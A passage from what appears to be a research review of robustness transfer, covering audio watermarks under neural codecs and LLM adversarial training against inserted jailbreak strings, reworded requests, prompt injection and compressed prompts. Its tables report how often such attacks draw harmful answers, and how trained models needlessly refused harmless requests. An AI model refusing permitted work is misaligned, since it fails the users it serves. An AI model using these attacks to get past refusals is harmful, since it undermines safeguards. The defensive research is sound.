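| AudioSeal, retrained | 41% | 95% | 99% or more | 79% | 0% |
| SilentCipher | 45% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| SilentCipher, retrained | 95% | 0% | 85% | 6% | 0% |

EnCodec ran at 12 or 24 kbps, and MP3 at 64 kbps or more. Part of a watermark can survive the codec even when the score is zero. After EnCodec, 64% of Timbre's bits were still correct, which is better than guessing but far too few to recover a 30-bit message.

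Retraining made SilentCipher much more robust to MP3 but only slightly more robust to either neural codec. The retrained watermark was also louder, which may explain part of the improvement with MP3. Compression was not always the most damaging edit. Turning the waveform upside down, a change listeners can't normally hear, prevented the original AudioSeal from recovering any complete message.

Özer and colleagues argue that if neural codecs remove everything listeners can't notice, no imperceptible watermark will survive them. That may be true, but existing codecs are far from removing everything listeners can't notice, and some watermarks from 2026 survive several of them.

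The audio studies also disagree about particular systems. Özer and colleagues never recovered a complete AudioSeal message after DAC, but Brulec and colleagues recovered 90% of complete messages at the mildest DAC setting they tried. Brulec and colleagues tested only speech, and the two studies may have used different versions of AudioSeal. Neither study shows which of these differences, if any, explains the results.

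### From MP3 to neural codecs and back

*Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) is the clearest test of whether training on conventional compression helps with neural codecs. Juvela and Wang train a generator to produce speech that a detector can easily recognise as synthetic. They trained versions of the same system with no codec, with DAC, and with MP3 and Opus at one or several bit rates. As in Video Seal, they used a straight-through estimator to get gradients past the conventional codecs.

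The table gives equal error rates. An equal error rate is the detector's error rate at the threshold where it misses marked speech as often as it flags real speech. Guessing gives 50%.

| Codec in the test | Trained with no codec | Trained on DAC | Trained on MP3 and Opus, 16 kbps | Trained on MP3 and Opus, four rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC, 8 kbps | 24.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| MP3, 16 kbps | 48.4% | 6.8% | 4.8% | 8.4% |
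| MP3, 32 kbps | 11.5% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| Opus, 16 kbps | 41.6% | 31.7% | 5.2% | 10.5% |
| Vorbis, lowest quality | 27.1% | 30.2% | 5.8% | 12.1% |

Training on conventional compression can help a watermark survive a neural codec. In the first row, the error under DAC falls from 24.7% to 4.0% or 5.6%, even though neither of those two versions was trained with a neural codec. Part of the gain may come from a stronger watermark, since these versions also sounded worst to listeners.

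The error under DAC did not rise or fall steadily with the bit rate used in training. Training at 32 kbps left it at 24.9%, training at 64 kbps raised it to 77.0%, far worse than guessing, and training at 128 kbps cut it to 10.2%. The version trained at 32 kbps had a 15% error even on uncompressed speech, so its training may have gone badly. Repeated training runs would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

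Training on DAC helped a lot with MP3, less with Opus at its lowest rate, and not at all with Vorbis at its lowest quality. Juvela and Wang describe the transfer to conventional codecs as good, which is fair for MP3 but too generous for Vorbis.

DAC is also one of the milder neural codecs. No experiment isolates whether training on MP3 helps with codecs near 1 kbps, but results from finished systems strongly suggest that it doesn't. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) found that AudioSeal, which was trained on both MP3 and EnCodec, withstood MP3 and Opus perfectly. Under four neural codecs at about 1 to 4 kbps, its detection rate was between 0.9% and 2.2%, where guessing gives 1%. With scores that low, its training can't have provided any useful protection against these codecs, whatever a version trained without MP3 and EnCodec would have scored.

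### From one neural codec to another

The same paper by Juvela has the best evidence on transfer between neural codecs. It compares seven watermarking systems that differ only in the codec used in training. Each system marks speech without embedding a message. The figures are again detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate. The columns show the training codec and the rows show the test condition.

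| Test | None | EnCodec | DAC | Speech-Tokenizer | Mimi | SNAC | Mimi and SNAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 21% | 89% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 97% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 1% | 100% | 6% | 22% | 98% | 89% | 98% |
| DAC, 8 kbps | 1% | 7% | 100% | 64% | 96% | 87% | 98% |
| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kbps | 1% | 2% | 2% | 99% | 28% | 57% | 63% |
| NanoCodec, 1.9 kbps | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 74% | 71% | 77% |
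| Mimi, 1.1 kbps | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 97% | 45% | 84% |
| SNAC, 1.0 kbps | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 97% | 80% |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 41% | 9% | 34% | 49% | 57% | 60% | 87% |
| Low-pass filter, 4 kHz | 99% | 4% | 57% | 92% | 41% | 34% | 69% |

Without codec training (the first column), the system performs at or near chance under every neural codec, so nearly all of the score above 1% or 2% in those rows comes from that training.

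Robustness from training on Mimi or SNAC, the codecs with the lowest bit rates, carried over very well to EnCodec and DAC, but training on EnCodec or DAC barely helped against Mimi and SNAC. Juvela suggests that a codec with a low bit rate and good sound forces the watermark into a more essential part of the signal. Belinkov and Bisk found a similar asymmetry in their translation experiments, where training on scrambled words made models robust to swapped letters, but not the reverse.

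But bit rate can't be the whole explanation. SpeechTokenizer has a higher bit rate than NanoCodec, yet the Mimi-trained system detected 28% of marks after SpeechTokenizer and 74% after NanoCodec. SpeechTokenizer also works at a lower sampling rate, which removes the highest frequencies. The Mimi and SNAC systems do poorly under a low-pass filter, so this loss may partly explain the lower detection rate. Transfer between Mimi and SNAC was also uneven, at 45% in one direction and 2% in the other, although their bit rates are nearly equal.

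The system trained on EnCodec detected only 21% of marks even in unedited speech, because all its training examples had passed through EnCodec. It apparently learned to find the mark only in EnCodec's output, which would explain its bad results elsewhere. MBRS avoided this problem with JPEG by including undistorted images in its training. A fairer test of transfer from EnCodec would include unedited speech in the training.

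Training on both Mimi and SNAC gave the broadest protection and roughly doubled detection after MP3 compression at 32 kbps. But detection after low-pass filtering fell from 99% to 69%. Listeners heard no clear difference between the watermarked speech and natural speech.

Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, report transfer that looks even stronger. They retrained Timbre with FACodec and several ordinary edits, then tested it on two codecs not used in the retraining. Its F1 score rose from 0.077 to 0.994 under EnCodec at 6 kbps, and from 0.029 to 0.895 under TiCodec. F1 combines the share of marks found with the share of detections that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

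The new training edits included FACodec, used in 10% of steps, but also noise, filtering and the removal of quiet frequencies, any of which might help the watermark survive a codec. Without a version that leaves out only FACodec, it is unclear how much of the gain is transfer from one neural codec to another. The watermark also became much more audible. Its signal-to-noise ratio fell from 27.9 to 14.6 decibels, and PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality, fell from 4.0 to 3.1. Further changes to the system brought PESQ back to 4.0 and kept F1 at 0.982 under EnCodec and 0.838 under TiCodec, so this protection doesn't depend on poor sound.

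### Putting the mark in the code

Another approach is to put the watermark into a codec's code. Brulec and colleagues add a learned pattern that depends only on the 16-bit message to EnCodec's code, then use the unchanged decoder to produce the sound. About 46% of the pattern survived another pass through EnCodec at 24 kbps, compared with 24% of a random change of equal size. Shuffling the pattern over time hardly affected how much survived. Shuffling it between the code's 128 channels reduced survival to the level of random changes, so the learned pattern evidently uses channels that the codec preserves.

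They trained one version with EnCodec in the loop and another with only ordinary edits such as noise and filtering:

| EnCodec in the test | Marks detected, ordinary edits | Marks detected, EnCodec added | Full messages, ordinary edits | Full messages, EnCodec added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 kbps | 99.9% | 99.9% | 63.1% | 84.0% |
| 6 kbps | 90.5% | 92.5% | 13.1% | 37.0% |
| 3 kbps | 51.2% | 54.6% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

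Detection hardly depended on training with the codec, but recovering the message did. The watermark passes through EnCodec's own decoder on its way into the sound, so this isn't quite transfer from noise to neural compression. Still, the result shows that where a watermark is embedded can matter more than the edits used in its training. The method reduces sound quality, because the recording has to go through EnCodec even before anyone compresses it.

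The version trained with EnCodec was detected at least 96.5% of the time under DAC, which was not used in its training, but only 6.9% of the time under TiCodec. Brulec and colleagues don't give results on these codecs for the version trained on ordinary edits, so the high detection rate under DAC may come from the position of the mark, from training on EnCodec, or from both.

Chen and colleagues adjust each recording, without training an encoder, until its code shifts in a secret direction. They do this using either one codec or several at once. After compression with SNAC, the single-codec version of their mark was detectable in 58% to 93% of recordings, depending on the collection, compared with at most 8% for AudioSeal, WavMark and SilentCipher. They then tested the surviving marks on other codecs and sampling rates.

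They conclude that transfer depends mainly on how similar the codecs' designs are, and that using several codecs works better than using one. Their results only weakly support the second claim. The best version used SNAC alone, and on average about 99% of the marks that survived SNAC also survived the other codecs. The average was 94% for a version that used SNAC and two settings of DAC, and 64% for one that used SNAC, DAC and the less similar FunCodec. Adding a dissimilar codec may have forced a compromise that weakened the mark against every codec. These averages leave out marks that SNAC destroyed, so they overstate how often a mark would survive an unfamiliar codec.

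## Language models trained on perturbed embeddings and tested on inserted text

Like a neural codec, a language model first turns its input into lists of numbers. Each token (a word or piece of a word) gets one vector, called its embedding. Developers can train the model against small changes to these vectors rather than to the words. The number of vectors stays the same, so this training includes no inserted or deleted tokens. Even so, it makes models much better at refusing harmful requests that have an added string of text, though it helps less reliably when someone rewords the request. By contrast, training text classifiers on word substitution did almost nothing against insertion.

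Researchers perturb embeddings because it takes less computation than searching for harmful text. Unlike pixels or vectors, text can't change in small steps, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) needed 20 passes through the model to find a harmful change to a request's embeddings. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on inserted strings, needed 2,570 passes per string.

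### Refusals under shifted embeddings

Each of their training examples has a harmful request x, a refusal y (always the same short apology) and a harmful answer ŷ. For each update, the method works as follows:

1. Add a vector δᵢ of length at most ε to each token's embedding, and take ten gradient steps towards the changes that make ŷ most likely.
2. Adjust the model to make ŷ less likely and y more likely under those changes.
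3. Train on ordinary conversations at the same time, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

Leaving out the weights on each part, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\Big[\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

where E(x) is the list of embeddings, and u and v are an ordinary request and its answer. The group calls this method CAT. A variant, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It aims to raise the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer by a fixed factor compared with the original model (about 7.4 in the main setting), which discourages larger changes.

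The table shows how often 40 harmful requests got a harmful answer, and how many of 40 harmless requests the model answered.

| Model | Training | Inserted string | Rewritten request | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70.0% | 27.5% | 100% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 15.0% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25.0% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
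| | CAPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 90.0% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |

Inserted strings succeeded far less often against every trained model. On a fifth model, Zephyr-7B, their success rate fell from 75% to 5%. Results for rewritten requests were uneven: training cut their success rate on Zephyr from 87.5% to 10%, but CAT barely reduced it on Mistral and did not reduce it on Phi-3-Mini.

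To check whether some of this gain came from more practice at refusing, Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's training on Gemma and Phi-3-Mini without any embedding changes. The success rate of inserted strings fell by 2.5 points, or one request in 40, on one model and rose by the same amount on the other. With the embedding changes, it fell by 52.5 and 25 points. On these two models, then, robustness to changed vectors did transfer to inserted text. The group reported no such control for rewritten requests.

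An appended string is a mild kind of insertion, though, since the request stays where it was. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the extra text broke up the request.

The training also caused needless refusals. After CAT, Phi-3-Mini refused about a third of the harmless requests, which were commands phrased like the harmful training examples. Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions, having refused none before the training. R2D2 did worse, refusing 308 exam questions and answering only 42.5% of the harmless requests.

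### Later tests on inserted and rewritten requests

Work since 2024 has confirmed that the robustness transfers to inserted strings but found a larger loss in answer quality. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, repeated CAT on six models. On average, it cut the success of one inserted-string attack from 54% to 14%, and of one rewriting attack from 42% to 10%. But on ordinary requests, the rate at which a judge preferred the models' answers to those of an older model fell from 83% to 47%. For Mistral-7B it fell from 91% to 16%, so some of that model's apparent safety may just reflect poor answers.

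*MixAT* (2025) compares training on embedding changes with training on rewritten requests, and tests each against both kinds of edit. The table shows the results for Zephyr-7B. "Any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one tested attack succeeded, and the last column covers harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

| Training | Inserted string | Rewritten request | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
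|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Embedding changes | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten requests | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embedding changes to plain and rewritten requests | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Each kind of training helps most against the edits closest to it and somewhat against the others. These gains overstate transfer because the original Zephyr complied with 85% of unaltered harmful requests, so any refusal training would lower its rate of harmful answers on every test. Llama3-8B is a better test because it complied with only 25% of unaltered requests. Embedding training cut the success rate of inserted strings on Llama3-8B from 47.5% to 7.5%, but the success rate of rewritten requests rose from 67.5% to 70%.

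After embedding training, the model refused half of the harmless requests in the last column. It answered 95% of a list of simpler harmless requests like the one Xhonneux and colleagues had used, so their test made this side effect look smaller than it is.

Some rewordings still defeat refusal training, with or without embedding changes. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this to the narrow range of requests in the training data. In their tests on Llama3-8B, embedding training reduced the success rate of inserted strings from 39% to 4%, but that of one set of natural rewordings only from 98% to 88%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rate fell from 92% to 9% for inserted strings and from 99% to 92% for the rewordings. Their version of CAT did not limit the size of the embedding changes, so it does not exactly replicate the 2024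 method.

Hu and colleagues then added training on more varied harmful requests written by a text generator. On Llama3-8B, training on these requests alone cut the success rate of rewordings to 23% and of inserted strings to 20%. Combining it with embedding changes gave rates of 32% and 8%. The generator works in the same way as the one that produced the test rewordings, so much of the improvement against rewordings comes from training on similar text, not from robustness carrying over from another kind of edit. An attacker free to choose among five attacks succeeded on 36% of requests against the combined training, compared with 88% against either kind alone.

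Embedding training has been less useful against prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions meant to hijack the model reading it. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) put ten adjustable vectors in or beside the injected text and searched for harmful values. Depending on the version, the trained model followed 2.2% to 7.0% of injections, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on fixed text examples and 98% for an undefended model. Both methods worked on this test, but the search over vectors added nothing. Because the test used fixed injections, it left almost no room for improvement, and a stronger attack might have shown a difference between the methods.

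Chen and colleagues had more success against stronger attacks by searching over real text. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, on injections that a search had optimised against a smaller model, and also changed the training loss. Three attacks not used in training succeeded in 2% to 13% of cases, compared with 90% to 94% after training on fixed examples. As in the *REPLICANT* malware tests, these attacks differ from those used in training only in how they search, so the result doesn't show transfer to a different kind of edit. The embedding experiments above used models from 2023 and 2024, so it is unclear how well their results hold for the strongest current models.

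### Short strings in training, long strings in the test

Searching over real text takes more compute as the string gets longer, so a developer would like to train on short strings and still resist long ones. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that the length of the training strings needs to be only about the square root of the length of the attacker's. The longer attack uses more of the same kind of edit the model was trained on, so it counts as "trained on, outside range" rather than as a new edit type.

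Their theorem concerns a much simpler model, with a single layer of linear attention (the operation by which language models combine information from different positions). Its prompt contains N worked examples, each with d input numbers and an answer computed by a hidden linear rule, followed by a question to answer by the same rule. The attacker appends M more examples and may shift the inputs of each by a distance of up to ε. If training uses M_train such examples and the test uses M_test, the expected worst-case squared error R satisfies

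$$R \;\le\; O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The last term comes from two effects:

1. An attacker with M examples has an influence that grows roughly as M²/N², provided M is small compared with N.
2. Training against that influence shrinks the model's weights, roughly in inverse proportion to it. The damage in the test depends on the attacker's influence there multiplied by the square of the weights. This gives (M_test²/N²) ÷ (M_train²/N²)², which equals the expression in the last term.

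The term therefore depends on the fourth power of the training length but only the square of the test length. If the attacker's string becomes four times as long, doubling the training string's length keeps the term the same.

The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, strings no longer than a fixed multiple of the prompt, and an ε that grows as √d. It also assumes that training starts from special weights, runs indefinitely, and minimises an upper bound on the loss instead of the loss itself. The result is only a loose upper bound on the error. When M_train equals the square root of M_test, the last term is of order N², so the rule keeps the bound from growing with the length of the attacker's string but doesn't make the bound small.

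Fu and colleagues then trained five real language models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, on strings of 5 to 50 tokens found by search, and tested them on strings of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token strings reduced the attack's success by at least 30% at every test length. It took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token strings.

When the test used the same search method as the training, the attack's success rate correlated with √M_test/M_train at above 0.7 on all five models. This is better evidence for training on short strings than for the square root. Longer training strings lower the success rate and longer test strings raise it, so many other formulas with M_train in the denominator would probably correlate well too. With other search methods, the correlation was often weak or absent. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.26 for one method and 0.00 for another.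 For some methods, the correlation was low because training had already reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

The group also tested rewritten requests, a different type of edit. Against Vicuna-7B, their success rate fell from 84% to 53% after training on 5-token strings, 42% with 20 tokens and 55% with 50. On Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 71% to 20%, 25% and 26%, respectively. Training on inserted strings seems to help with rewriting, but longer strings add little or nothing. Without comparison to a model trained to refuse unaltered requests, it is unclear how much of this gain is transfer.

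Fu and Wang later used a similar simplified model to explain why perturbing embeddings in training protects against changes to the input. In their bound, a larger ε in training lowers the worst-case error. But their attacker only alters the last M of the N examples already in the prompt, so the theorem doesn't cover insertion, and the evidence for transfer to inserted text is still experimental.

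### Compressed prompts

Compression, unlike insertion, shortens a prompt. Some systems save computation by using an encoder to turn a long text into a few vectors, which the language model receives in place of the tokens. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) passed entire requests through two such encoders, ICAE and ARC, and counted how often the model refused harmful requests from two standard collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

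| Model and encoder | HarmBench, full text | HarmBench, compressed | AdvBench, full text | AdvBench, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 57.5% | 16.5% | 62.7% | 20.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, ICAE | 99.0% | 77.0% | 99.6% | 91.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 28.5% | 23.5% | 42.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 84.0% | 47.5% | 93.5% | 70.2% |

Refusals fell in every case, by between 5 and 42 points. These figures may overstate the danger, because a muddled answer to a badly compressed request also counts as a failure to refuse.

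Nguyen and Lin suggest that the encoders keep a request's meaning but lose the features that trigger refusal. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates refused requests from answered ones. After compression with ICAE, harmful requests mostly moved to the "answered" side. That can't be the full explanation, because the same shift appeared in Llama 2, which still refused most compressed requests. The ability to refuse survives compression, since adding a correction to the compressed vectors brought Mistral v0.2's refusals on HarmBench back up to 57.5%, the same as with full text.

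These models had ordinary refusal training without embedding changes, so the experiment measures the harm from compression, not whether robustness to embedding changes carries over to compression. No one seems to have trained a model on embedding changes yet and then tested it on compressed or shortened prompts.

Such a test would need at least three versions of one model: the original, one fine-tuned on harmful requests and refusals, and one fine-tuned on the same data with changes to the embeddings. The measure of transfer would be how many more compressed harmful requests the third version refuses than the second. Each version would need its own encoder, trained in the same way, because fine-tuning changes how a model responds to vectors, and an encoder trained for the original might not work with the other two. The researchers would also have to check that each compressed prompt still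 conveys the request, and include harmless prompts to detect a model that refuses everything.

Training on perturbed embeddings could help a model handle prompts compressed by an encoder but not prompts shortened by dropping words, so the two need separate tests. An encoder's vectors generally match no real token, much like perturbed embeddings, whereas dropping words leaves only the vectors of real tokens.
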